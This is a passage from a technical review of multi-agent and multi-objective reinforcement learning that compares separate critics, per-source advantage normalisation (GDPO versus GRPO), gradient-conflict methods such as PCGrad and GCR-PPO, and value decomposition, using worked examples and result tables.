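| 7 | 29.33 | 32.43 | 31.23 | 0.812 | 0.820 | 0.821 |
| 10 | 19.45 | 22.16 | 22.34 | 0.815 | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| 14 | 12.14 | 12.72 | 13.43 | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.819 |

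Training with one critic per drone gave a higher reward than training with a single critic at every team size. The lead was 5 per cent with two drones and 29 per cent with six, but only 6 per cent with seven and 11 per cent with 14. Reward declined gradually under both methods, falling between 2 and 14 drones by 81 per cent with a single critic and by 80 per cent with a critic per drone. This gradual decline does not match Alon and Zhou's statement that single-critic training breaks down beyond three or four drones.

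Part of this decline may be due to shorter training. The actor was updated each time a fixed-size buffer filled, and larger teams had shorter episodes, so they received fewer updates over 150,000 episodes. Teams of two trained for about 8,000 to 9,700 updates, and teams of 14 for about 1,200. The number of updates also differed between methods. With six drones, training with one critic per drone involved 27 per cent more updates than training with a single critic, which could account for some of its lead.

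Alon and Zhou also tried duplicated standard control tasks and a simulated robot arm with conflicting targets. They report similar advantages there but give no figures.

### Balanced rewards and coordination

The similarity measure compares the vector of the drones' mean rewards, $\hat r$, with a vector of ones:

$$S=1-\Big|1-\frac{\hat r\cdot\mathbf 1}{|\hat r|\,|\mathbf 1|}\Big|$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It cannot exceed 1, so $S$ is simply that cosine. If the average reward is positive, this is the same as

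$$S=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the drones' rewards divided by their average. With two drones, a critic per drone reduced $c$ from roughly 0.50 to 0.41. With 14, it reduced it only from about 0.71 to 0.70. The improvement in balance therefore almost disappeared in the largest teams, where a single critic should have had the most trouble telling the drones apart.

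The measure shows whether training neglects some of the drones, which was part of the original complaint about lucrative rewards, but even a perfect score would not establish coordination. Two drones that earn 1 each score the same as two that earn 10 each. If one drone waits to let another pass, their rewards may become less equal even though the team does better.

Alon and Zhou use episode length in place of collision counts, which would be more informative but are not given. They report that episode length was best with a critic per drone and worst with a single critic. Their update counts do not fit this ranking well. With a fixed buffer and the same number of episodes, the number of updates should be proportional to the average episode length over training. Yet the hybrid had more updates than the critic-per-drone version at every team size from two to seven. With seven drones, the hybrid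 had 3,284 updates, the single critic 2,620 and the critic-per-drone version 1,754. Some sessions may have stopped early, or the critic-per-drone teams may have had short episodes early in training and long ones later.

The plotted flight paths are better evidence that the drones took account of each other. Late in training, drones that each had their own critic adjusted speed and course to avoid collisions. In teams of 6 or 12 with a single critic, the paths looked random and ended in crashes. But avoiding collisions is a limited form of coordination, and the task had no reward that several drones could earn only by acting together, such as one for holding a formation.

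### Separating the critics from the advantage

Moving from the single critic to the hybrid both makes the critic predict a value for each drone and gives each drone's action its own advantage. Moving from the hybrid to a critic per drone keeps the same advantage formula but separates the networks and adds neurons, as Alon and Zhou acknowledge.

The hybrid beat the single critic at all eight team sizes. Separate networks improved on the hybrid at six sizes but did worse with three and seven drones. With six drones, the hybrid gained 3.3 points over the single critic and separate networks gained 9.8. With ten drones, the gains were 2.7 and 2.9 points. The step that the hybrid shares with the full method therefore gave the more consistent benefit.

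That leaves open whether better predictions or separate advantages produced the benefit. The three-way comparison does not include a useful control, in which each drone has its own critic but the critics' advantages are added up and the total is applied to every action. This would keep the separate predictions but return to shared credit.

The single-critic baseline may also have used a different form of clipping. Standard PPO clips one ratio for the whole action, while the formula above clips each component separately. If every component of each drone's three-part action becomes 3 per cent more likely, the joint ratio is $1.03^6\approx1.19$ for two drones, just under the usual limit of 1.2, and $1.03^{12}\approx1.43$ for four. If the baseline used a joint ratio, clipping would have restricted its updates more as the team grew, however good its critic was. One figure caption also mentions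 a recurrent "parent network" that balances the critics' estimates, but the published algorithm has no such step.

All three versions use an actor with access to every drone's state, so the experiment does not test decentralised execution. In flight, a central computer would need up-to-date information from the whole fleet and a reliable link to send commands back. MAPPO's actors do not need such a link, and *Shared Backbone PPO for Multi-UAV Communication Coverage with Connection Preservation* (2026) describes the same arrangement for drone swarms.

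More information does not guarantee a better actor, either. Arcieri and colleagues found that, on a network of 52 track sections, a policy given all the states as one flat vector performed worse than policies that processed the same information according to the track's layout.

Alon and Zhou consider separate critics especially useful when drones join or leave during an episode, because training can add or drop a critic without disturbing the others. But their actor's input and output also depend on the number of drones, so the actor would have to be adapted.

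### Later use

There appears to be no independent replication or detailed published criticism of the 2020 experiments, although the code and simulator are public. *A Survey on UAV Control with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ekechi, Elfouly and colleagues, 2025) does not include the method in its comparison tables.

A model of the European carbon market in *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026) uses one critic with a separate output for each agent, much like the hybrid, but gives each agent its own actor. It also normalises each agent's value targets separately, so that agents with large rewards do not dominate the critic's training. The railway critic of Arcieri and colleagues also has one output per agent, but their actor is shared. They did not compare this critic with a single-output one, so their good results do not show how much the separate outputs contributed.

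Other drone research uses "multi-critic" for a different split. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotors* (Xing, Geles and colleagues, 2024) uses several critics to train one policy for different flying tasks, such as stabilising a drone at high speed, rather than to divide credit among drones in a fleet.

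## Whether splitting the critic changes what the policy learns

Separate critics sometimes lead to much better policies than a single critic, as with the robot that learned to kick off steep walls. In theory, splitting the critic should make no difference. For one policy and one discount factor, the exact values of the reward sources add up to the value of the summed reward, and the advantages that reach the actor add up in the same way. Any difference in the learned policy must come from errors in the learned values, from different discounts, or from a change in how the update normalises, weights or clips the sources.

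### Why the values add up

Let the reward at each step be $r_t=\sum_k w_k r^k_t$. The value of a state under policy $\pi$ is then

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{l\ge0}\gamma^l\sum_k w_k r^k_{t+l}\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big]=\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{l\ge0}\gamma^l r^k_{t+l}\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big]=\sum_k w_k V^{k}(s)$$

The middle step only reorders the sums. It is valid only if every term uses the same policy and the same $\gamma$. The policy must be the same because each expectation averages over the futures it produces, and $\gamma$ must be the same because one discount has to multiply all the sources at each step.

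The temporal-difference errors add up in the same way. In the earlier example, a drone's predicted value rose from −10 to −9 while it received −0.3, which gave an error of 0.79. Suppose distance accounts for −0.1 of the reward and a change in value from −7 to −6.5, and formation accounts for the rest. The two errors are

$$-0.1-0.99\cdot6.5+7=0.465,\qquad -0.2-0.99\cdot2.5+3=0.325$$

and their sum is again 0.79. Generalised advantage estimation is a weighted sum of such errors, so $\hat A_t=\sum_k w_k\hat A^k_t$ whenever all the sources share $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. This holds at every recorded step, even if the critics are wrong, provided that the single critic's prediction equals the weighted sum of the separate ones.

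The actor's gradient depends on the critics only through this sum. If the critics are exact and their estimates are simply added, splitting the critic therefore doesn't change the expected gradient, and four agents in the lifting game still drift towards collecting. Splitting the critic by agent doesn't change it either, if training updates every drone's action using the sum of all the drones' advantages. Alon and Zhou's method updates each drone's action using only that drone's own advantage, so it can change the expected gradient.

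### Eight values for one objective

In *DriveZero* (2026), a team at the car maker Xiaomi trained a simulated car with PPO and a critic that has eight outputs. One output predicts the penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and another predicts a bonus for reaching a goal. The other six cover aspects of driving quality, such as comfort, speeding and distance to the kerb.

The reward multiplies the six quality scores, each between 0 and 1, so that good scores can't make up for a bad one. A product doesn't divide naturally into six rewards, so the team divides it in proportion to how far each score falls short of 1. If comfort scores 0.8, the kerb score is 0.5 and the rest are perfect, the product is 0.4. The comfort output is trained on two sevenths of that and the kerb output on five sevenths. Because the worst score gets the largest share of a positive reward, a high value on the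 kerb output does not mean that the car stays well clear of kerbs. The identity still holds, because it requires only that the shares add up to the original reward.

All eight of the critic's outputs use a discount of 0.99 and a $\lambda$ of 0.95, and training normalises only the summed advantage. So, apart from rounding, the actor receives the same advantage as it would from a single critic that predicted the sum of the eight outputs. Splitting the critic can therefore help only by making that sum more accurate. On nuPlan, a driving benchmark, the trained car beat a replay of the human drivers' recorded routes. But *DriveZero* reports no results for a single-critic version, so its scores don't show whether eight outputs predict better than one.

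### When better predictions matter

How much the critic's accuracy matters depends on the GAE parameter $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, the critic's errors cannot bias the actor's update, so a better critic only reduces noise. At lower values, its errors can change the direction of the expected gradient. Small differences between policies can then grow, because each PPO policy is trained on data it collects itself.

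It is less obvious why separate critics should predict better. If both kinds of critic are linear in the same fixed features and fitted by least squares, the separate predictions add up to the single critic's prediction. Any gain must therefore come from how neural networks learn their features or from how the optimiser trains them. If $e_k$ is the error for source $k$, with weights already included, a single critic minimises $(\sum_k e_k)^2$ and separate critics minimise $\sum_k e_k^2$. Errors of +1 on distance and −1 on formation cancel in the single critic's loss. The separate critics' loss penalises both errors, which could help in new states where they would no longer cancel.

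*Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the cleaner tests of this effect, using DDPG, a single-agent forerunner of MADDPG. One version had a single value output. Another had an output for each reward source and added the outputs with equal weight. These outputs shared every layer but the last, so the split added few parameters. A third version also changed the weights during training, favouring rewards that the robot already earned easily or that varied widely. The table shows the mean return and standard deviation over 10 runs on three simulated walking tasks.

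| Task | One output | One output per source | One output per source, changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,477 ± 98 | 3,539 ± 24 | 3,600 ± 31 |
| Walker2d | 2,399 ± 1,170 | 3,162 ± 1,264 | 3,218 ± 1,145 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,423 ± 620 | 12,749 ± 502 | 12,895 ± 528 |

Splitting the output raised the mean return on all three tasks, but no gain was more than twice its standard error, and returns on Walker2d, where the gain was 32 per cent, varied enormously between runs. On a two-legged robot with six reward sources, the total reward began to rise after about 4,000 episodes with the split critic and 6,000 without it. The robots trained with and without the split critic walked up slopes about equally well, however, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the split had little effect there. These results suggest a modest benefit, mostly in learning speed. But they come from single robots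 with frequent rewards, and separate critics might help more when a coordination reward is rare.

### Discounts that reverse a decision

Separate critics also allow a different discount for each source, which changes the objective even if every prediction is exact. Suppose a manoeuvre costs the escort team 1 unit of distance reward now and earns 3 units of formation reward 20 steps later. With a common discount of 0.99, it is worth

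$$-1+0.99^{20}\cdot3\approx+1.45$$

If formation has a discount factor of 0.9 instead, the later gain shrinks to about 0.36 and the manoeuvre is worth −0.64. A team that learns to avoid the manoeuvre is correctly optimising the designer's objective, which the new discount factor has changed.

Using a different $\lambda$ for each reward is safer because it leaves the objective unchanged. With exact critics, the expected advantage is the same at every $\lambda$, so the choice affects only the bias and noise of the estimate. A designer could therefore use $\lambda=1$ for a rare coordination reward, whose critic is probably poor, and a lower value for a frequent reward.

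### When normalisation helps coordination

When per-source normalisation subtracts the mean of each advantage, the expected gradient doesn't change. Dividing by the spread $\sigma_k$ does change it, and the actor learns as if each weight were

$$w_k^{\text{eff}}=\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}$$

In the earlier example, an unrelated source such as target distance has a spread of 10 and coordination has a spread of 1. If training adds the two and then rescales the total to a spread of 1, coordination ends up with a spread of $1/\sqrt{101}\approx0.10$. If training normalises each source first, both have a spread of 1 and their sum has a spread of $\sqrt2$. The final rescaling then leaves coordination with a spread of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, about seven times as much. Coordination now accounts for half the variance instead of 1 per cent.

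A single critic with a formation weight of 10 would produce the same balance, with the same side effect on formation's value relative to distance. That side effect does little harm if the unrelated source is mostly noise that the agents can't influence.

### When normalisation teaches agents to collect

Normalisation can also work against coordination, as the lift-or-collect game shows. When two agents each lift half the time, the gradient towards lifting is +2. Here the lifting reward $R=6$ and the collecting reward $r=1$ count as separate sources. Both agents lift in a quarter of the games, so the lifting reward has a standard deviation of $6\sqrt{\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34}\approx2.60$. The number of agents that collect has a variance of one half, so the collecting reward has a standard deviation of about 0.71.

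| | Lifting reward | Collecting reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient towards lifting | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Gradient after per-source normalisation | +1.15 | −1.41 | −0.26 |

Equal-weight normalisation reverses the sign, and the agents learn to collect for a team reward of 2 when they could have had 6. For two agents that both lift with probability $p$, the normalised gradient is

$$\frac{pR}{R\sqrt{p^2(1-p^2)}}-\frac{r}{r\sqrt{2p(1-p)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p^2}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)}}$$

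Both $R$ and $r$ cancel, so the method discards the size of each reward. A joint-lift reward of one million would give the same −0.26. The expression is also negative whenever $p$ is below 1, so after equal-weight normalisation two agents learn to collect unless they start out always lifting. With the original rewards, they learn to lift if they start above $p=0.17$.

A weight on the normalised lifting advantage restores the sign if

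$$w>\sqrt{\frac{1+p}{2p}}$$

The weight has to be above about 1.22 at $p=0.5$ and above about 2.35 at $p=0.1$. The designer therefore still has to choose a weight, which no longer multiplies rewards in their original units.

Normalisation corrects for differences in scale but not in difficulty, so its effect depends on which source has the larger spread. In the escort example, it raised the influence of coordination because the coordination advantage was small. In the lifting game, the coordination reward is larger, so normalisation strengthens the collecting reward, even though collecting is already easier.

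### Normalising without a critic: GDPO

Language-model training provides a test of normalisation with no critic to split. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model writes several answers to the same question. The advantage of each answer is its total reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward separately within the group:

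$$A_k^{(j)}=\frac{r_k^{(j)}-\text{mean}_j(r_k)}{\text{std}_j(r_k)},\qquad A^{(j)}=\sum_k w_kA_k^{(j)}$$

Here $j$ is the answer and $k$ the reward. A final step normalises the sums over the whole batch, so the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Without that step, some training runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues object that GRPO can give different outcomes the same advantage. Suppose a model writes two answers, and one of them earns nothing. GRPO gives the other answer an advantage of +0.71 whether it earns one reward of 1 or two. GDPO gives that answer +0.71 for one reward and +1.41 for two, before its final step. The problem arises because GRPO divides by the spread of each small group. MAPPO normalises over a large batch, where totals of 1 and 2 stay distinct, so the objection applies only partly to teams.

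Another of their examples doesn't work. Three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each totals 1. They say GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages, but the two normalised rewards are opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and the advantages are all zero.

The effect is clearer in a group of four answers where one earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and the last earns nothing. The first three all have a total of 1, but GDPO gives 0.63 to the answer with the rarer reward and 0.37 to each of the other two. *BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, presents this sensitivity as a benefit, because adding the rewards first discards information about the trade-off between them. Whether that information is useful depends on the designer's goal. If the goal is the sum of the rewards, equal totals should get equal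 credit, so favouring the rarer reward is a distortion. It may be an improvement if the designer wants progress on both rewards and has only guessed the weights.

The experiments mostly favour GDPO. Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model's accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and its outputs had the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. The larger model gained less from GDPO, with 40.9 against 39.2 per cent accuracy and 82.2 against 81.6 per cent correct format.

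They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which distinguishes a total of 1 from a total of 2. The smaller model then never learned the format, probably because the correctness reward could vary by 6 points and the format reward by only 1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies the format reward when all the answers in a group are equally correct, and this version lacks that amplification.

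In the math task, the model received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). The table shows results on AIME, a hard math competition for high school students.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
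| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Before training, between 71 and 92 per cent of the answers were too long. Both GRPO and GDPO therefore lost some accuracy in exchange for much shorter answers, and GDPO lost less. Across three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in 10 and tied in one. Liu and colleagues say GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO, which is true of length but not of accuracy.

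The policy still learned the easy reward first under GDPO. With both GDPO and GRPO, the smallest model earned full marks for length within about 100 training steps while its correctness fell. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, this change raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, although 12.3 per cent of its answers were now too long. Under GRPO, it raised accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent. Changing the normalisation from GRPO's to GDPO's improved accuracy by about as much as changing the reward did. For the escort drones, the equivalent would be to give the distance reward only while the formation holds, but that would make the distance reward as rare as good formation.

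With three rewards for writing code, the benefit shifted to the smaller rewards. On the main one, the share of test cases passed, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.7 percentage points of each other on all four benchmarks, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers were less often too long. A change in effective weights would produce this pattern.

Reports from other groups are mixed. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator on two rewards, one for prompt-following and one for human preference. Both scores rose, whereas training on either reward alone lowered the other score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to language-model training, reports that none of four attempts with GDPO variants beat a baseline with a single combined reward. The guide's explanation is that separate normalisation dilutes the correctness reward, much as it dilutes the lifting reward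 above. It recommends making the extra rewards conditional on correctness. One of the four runs ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the results are reason for caution but not a controlled comparison.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) raises a further problem with summing rewards first. If two rewards tend to move in opposite directions, their sum hardly varies, and dividing by its small spread magnifies noise. GDPO's final batch step still divides by the spread of a sum, although the paper says GDPO removes this problem. In the two-agent lifting game, the two sources have a correlation of −0.82, so their normalised sum has a spread of 0.61. Dividing by this spread enlarges the wrong gradient from −0.26 to −0.43. The spread is less likely to be close to zero across a whole batch than within a group of four answers.

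### Clipping each source separately

Separate advantages also allow PPO to clip each source's term before adding the terms together. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this for single agents that must follow any weighting a user chooses. They report that adding the advantages first cancels up to 65 per cent of their total size. This cancellation is part of the objective, because an action with advantages of +3 on distance and −1 on formation is worth +2 when the weights are equal. They also prove that clipping before or after adding makes no difference while the clip is inactive, unless some other step has already changed the separate advantages.

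The order of clipping and summing matters once an update has moved the policy far enough. Suppose this action has become 25 per cent more likely and the limit is 20 per cent. Clipping the summed advantage removes the gradient. Clipping each advantage separately removes only the distance gradient, so the formation advantage of −1 still lowers the action's probability. Beyond the limit, separate clipping pushes the policy back at least as strongly as clipping the sum, and so further restrains large updates.

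In an ablation, Ambadkar and colleagues applied the weights to the advantages before the PPO update. The average weighted return fell from 511 to 287 on a simulated humanoid, from 314 to 271 on a four-legged robot and from 247 to 238 on a hopping robot. Their method also normalises each objective's advantages, so the change may have affected normalisation as well as clipping.

### An ablation that would separate the effects

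An experiment could isolate each effect by comparing teams that differ in only one respect, with the same discount and $\lambda$ for every source.

| Effect | One team trains with | The other trains with |
|---|---|---|
| Critic size | One ordinary critic | One critic as large as all the separate ones together |
| Separate prediction | One large critic | A critic per source, with only the total advantage normalised |
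| Per-source normalisation | A critic per source, with only the total advantage normalised | A critic per source, with each advantage normalised |
| Separate critics at equal effective weights | One large critic, with reward weights copied from the $w_k/\sigma_k$ of the normalised run | A critic per source, with each advantage normalised |
| Per-source clipping | A clip on the summed advantage | A clip on each source |

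The copied weights have to match those in the normalised run throughout training, because the spreads change as the policy does. In the two-agent lifting game, normalisation multiplies the weight of collecting relative to lifting by 1.4 at $p=0.1$ and by 5.5 at $p=0.9$. Another option is to normalise in a way that preserves the ratios between rewards, as GCR-PPO does (see the next section).

Several published studies include part of this design. Huang and colleagues tested separate prediction with almost no change in critic size. The wall-kicking robot experiment also normalised only the total and produced much larger gains, but it did not control for critic size. Liu and colleagues tested normalisation without a critic. The skateboarding robot experiment comes closest to a comparison at equal effective weights. In that experiment, adjusting the weights alone closed more than half of the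 gap.

Other comparisons change two things at once. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary PPO with a version that has a separate value estimate for each reward source and changing weights. This version earned more reward than ordinary PPO on four of six simulated robot tasks and less on the other two. The separate value estimates, the changing weights or both could explain these differences.

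The closest test on cooperative teams is the hunting task used to evaluate IRAT, where a policy with two critics did better than one trained on the summed reward. None of these studies runs the whole series on a team with a coordination reward. Such an experiment would also have to tune every version's weights with equal effort. Otherwise, a gain attributed to normalisation could come from a balance between rewards that a short search would have found.

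## The case that the conflict lies in the network updates

Good value estimates may not be enough to teach the escort drones to hold formation. Even with several critics, all the estimates train the same actor, and a change to its weights that brings the drones closer to the target may also scatter them. On this view, the remedy is to change how training combines the updates for different objectives. The same argument applies to a critic shared across many tasks and to a network whose actor and critic share layers.

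### Two gradients and a projection

Suppose the actor has just two weights, and the gradients for distance and formation are

$$g_D=(4,0),\qquad g_F=(-1,1)$$

For a small step, an objective changes in proportion to the dot product of its gradient with the update. The plain sum of the two gradients is (3, 1). Using this sum as the update raises the distance objective by 12 and lowers the formation objective by 2 per unit of step size.

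Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define gradient conflict as a negative cosine between two gradients. Here the dot product is −4 and the cosine is about −0.71. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

$$\tilde g_F=g_F-\frac{g_F\cdot g_D}{\|g_D\|^2}\,g_D=(-1,1)+\tfrac{4}{16}(4,0)=(0,1)$$

$$\tilde g_D=g_D-\frac{g_D\cdot g_F}{\|g_F\|^2}\,g_F=(4,0)+\tfrac{4}{2}(-1,1)=(2,2)$$

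The new sum is (2, 3), which improves both objectives. A designer can also project only one gradient, which gives the other priority.

| Update | Combined vector | Change in distance | Change in formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | +12 | −2 |
| Both gradients projected | (2, 3) | +8 | +1 |
| Only formation projected (distance has priority) | (4, 1) | +16 | −3 |
| Only distance projected (formation has priority) | (1, 3) | +4 | +2 |

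Giving priority to distance hurts formation more than the plain sum does, because the projection removes the part of the formation gradient that opposed the distance gradient.

Conflict between gradients is not harmful by itself, because their plain sum is still the direction in which the total reward rises fastest. Yu, Kumar and colleagues expect trouble only when the conflicting gradients also differ greatly in size and curvature is high, meaning that the gradients change quickly along the step. The dominant objective then gains less than expected from the gradients, and the other loses more. They prove that a projected step can beat a plain one under these conditions if the learning rate is large enough. With very small steps, the plain sum is better for the total.

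### What projection leaves unbalanced

When training projects both gradients, objective $k$ improves by $\|g_k\|^2(1-\cos^2\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Each objective's gain is therefore proportional to the square of its gradient's length. In the example, the distance gradient is 2.8 times as long as the formation gradient, so distance gains 8 times as much. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (Menon, Tezaur and Jagtap, 2026) proposes a normalised version of PCGrad for networks that solve physics equations, which had lower errors than the original on the paper's benchmarks.

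Projection changes nothing when the gradients are at right angles. For example, the sum of (10, 0) and (0, 1) still points almost entirely along the longer gradient. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) reports this case in a model trained both to interpret and to generate images, where PCGrad amounted to plain averaging and left the difference in gradient size unchanged.

In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a correction for gradients that point in similar directions but differ in length. At one setting, it treats gradients of lengths 9 and 1 more as if their lengths were 3 and 1. The correction grows with the cosine between the gradients, and the update keeps the length of the plain sum. They trained a language model to be both useful and harmless, with three runs per version.

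| Update rule | Usefulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Rebalancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Rebalancing and projection | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Almost all the gain came from rebalancing. The gradients never conflicted in the runs with the plain sum or in those with projection only, so both rules made the same updates and the small difference between their scores is noise. Rebalancing has its own limitation, since its effect also shrinks to zero as the gradients approach a right angle.

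### GCR-PPO and its priorities

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, built projection into PPO for single robots. Their method, GCR-PPO, has one critic with a separate output, or head, for each reward component. Generalised advantage estimation turns each head's predictions into an advantage $A^k$. The method then centres each advantage and divides them all by the same number:

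$$\hat A^k=\frac{A^k-\mu_k}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{sum}}$ is the standard deviation of the summed advantages. Unlike per-source normalisation, this preserves the ratios between the components.

Each component then gets its own clipped PPO loss and gradient. GCR-PPO sorts the components into task rewards, such as following a speed command, and regularisers, such as a penalty for using too much torque. If a regulariser's gradient conflicts with a task gradient, GCR-PPO changes only the regulariser's gradient. It applies ordinary PCGrad to conflicts within either category. The actor's update is the sum of the resulting gradients.

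Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 tasks from the robot simulator IsaacLab, with 10 seeds each. They report the difference between the two methods' rewards divided by their average, so 80 per cent means a reward about 2.3 times as high. GCR-PPO had the higher mean reward on 10 tasks. Four of the gains and one of the losses were statistically significant. The average gain over all 13 tasks was 4.6 per cent, but two tasks, a humanoid and a walking robot that also uses its arms, accounted for nearly nine tenths of it, and the median gain was only 1 per cent. Gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicting pairs of gradients (a rank correlation of 0.74).

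They also added up to four style objectives to a running task, such as stride length and hip height, and up to six to a throwing task. The average gain was 79.7 per cent for running and 2.6 per cent for throwing. Ordinary PPO typically learned to run but not in the required style. An ablation compared three versions with PPO:

| Version | 13 IsaacLab tasks | Running and throwing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate critic heads, no projection | +2.1% | −12.0% |
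| Projection without priorities | +4.8% | −17.3% |
| Projection with priorities (GCR-PPO) | +4.6% | +41.2% |

Separate heads did not consistently help without projection, which fits the earlier argument that splitting a critic does not by itself change the objective. On the custom tasks, the outcome depended on the priorities. Without them, projection gained 30.5 per cent on running but lost 65.0 per cent on throwing. GCR-PPO lengthened training by up to 54 per cent, because every component needs its own gradient.

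None of these robots had teammates. For the escort team, the outcome would depend largely on whether the designer classed formation as a task reward or a regulariser. If it were a regulariser, each conflict would be resolved as in the third row of the two-weight example, where formation does worse than under the plain sum.

### Easy tasks that dominate the critic

The competition can also occur in the critic. In *TOPPO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on Meta-World, a benchmark in which one robot arm learns up to 50 manipulation tasks. There is no team, but the tasks compete for a shared network much as reward sources do. On a ten-task version, the longest critic gradient was about 497 times the length of the shortest. In the actor, which used advantages normalised for each task, the ratio was only 4.1.

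Li and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Tasks that the arm learns early produce large critic gradients, which shape the critic's shared features. The critic then makes poor predictions for harder tasks, which biases their advantage estimates, so the actor learns those tasks poorly. The actor's attempts at them then provide little useful data for the critic's next update.

TOPPO combines four remedies. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the critic, which reduced the average absolute cosine between different tasks' critic gradients from 0.34 to 0.20. Value normalisation, applied to each task separately, puts the prediction errors on a common scale. A rule called FairGrad chooses a weight $w_i$ for each task's critic gradient so that every task contributes equally to the combined update $d$:

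$$d=\sum_i w_i g_i,\qquad w_i\,(g_i\cdot d)=1\ \text{ for every task } i$$

When two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 10 and 1, FairGrad gives them weights of 0.1 and 1. It therefore corrects an imbalance that projection leaves unchanged. PCGrad handles the conflicts that remain in the actor.

The table shows success rates on the 50-task version as Li and colleagues added each remedy, averaged over 10 seeds.

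| Version | All 50 tasks | Worst ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.5% | 6.6% |
| + layer normalisation | 87.5% | 42.3% |
| + value normalisation per task | 88.9% | 48.9% |
| + FairGrad in the critic | 90.1% | 52.4% |
| + PCGrad in the actor | 90.9% | 56.5% |

Layer normalisation, the simplest of the four, accounts for more than two thirds of the gain on the worst tasks. PCGrad's 4-point gain is about the size of its standard error. With an older version of the rewards, whose scales differ more between tasks, value normalisation gave the largest gain once layer normalisation was in place, raising typical success by about 12 points. Replacing FairGrad with PCGrad in the critic made no clear difference.

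Rebalancing a critic has an advantage over rebalancing an actor, because the actor still maximises the same rewards. FairGrad ignores the size of each gradient, so using it in the actor would discard how much the designer wants each reward to count. In the critic, it changes only which predictions improve first or most.

### Conflict between joint actions

Updates can also conflict when a team has a single reward. In *Gradient-Protected Value Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Dou and colleagues (2026) study this in methods like QMIX, which have no actor. Each agent learns a utility for each of its actions, and a mixing network combines the chosen utilities into a team value that never falls when one of them rises. Training on a recorded joint action therefore updates the utility of each individual action in it.

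In the four-agent lifting game, a successful joint lift raises every agent's utility for lifting. If one agent collects instead, the other three agents' utilities for lifting fall. This is another instance of relative overgeneralisation, this time in the updates of a value-based method.

Gradient-Protected Value Decomposition (GPVD) groups similar states and looks in each group for the joint action with the highest estimated return, provided that it exceeds the team's current best estimate. It then searches the group for joint actions that share at least one agent's choice with that action but have a prediction error of the opposite sign. GPVD reduces the weight of those samples in the loss, for example to a fifth of its original value. A bonus for rarely visited states helps the team find good joint actions. A lucky outcome can still mislead the method by producing a high estimate.

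Hou and colleagues tested GPVD on cooperative teams, using five random seeds. In one task, eight predators hunt eight prey on a grid. A capture by at least two predators earns a reward of 10, and a lone attempt receives −2. QMIX and two of its more flexible successors failed to learn the task, while GPVD and an earlier weighted version of QMIX succeeded. GPVD learned faster than weighted QMIX, but in this task it also gave extra weight to the best joint actions.

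Results on two StarCraft maps isolate the effect of the protection. With five marines against six, QMIX won 58 per cent of games, GPVD without protection won 63 per cent and the full method won 67 per cent. With eight against nine, the win rates were 76, 83 and 92 per cent. On MMM2, removing the protection lowered the win rate by only 2 points, while removing the novelty bonus lowered it by 26. The protection therefore helps StarCraft teams, but exploration sometimes matters more.

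### Keeping cooperation after agents have learned it

All these experiments test whether agents learn to coordinate. In October 2026, Hao, Yue and colleagues asked in *After Cooperation Is Learned* whether further training can destroy cooperation that two agents have already learned. They examined the conflict between the actor and the critic when both use the same lower layers.

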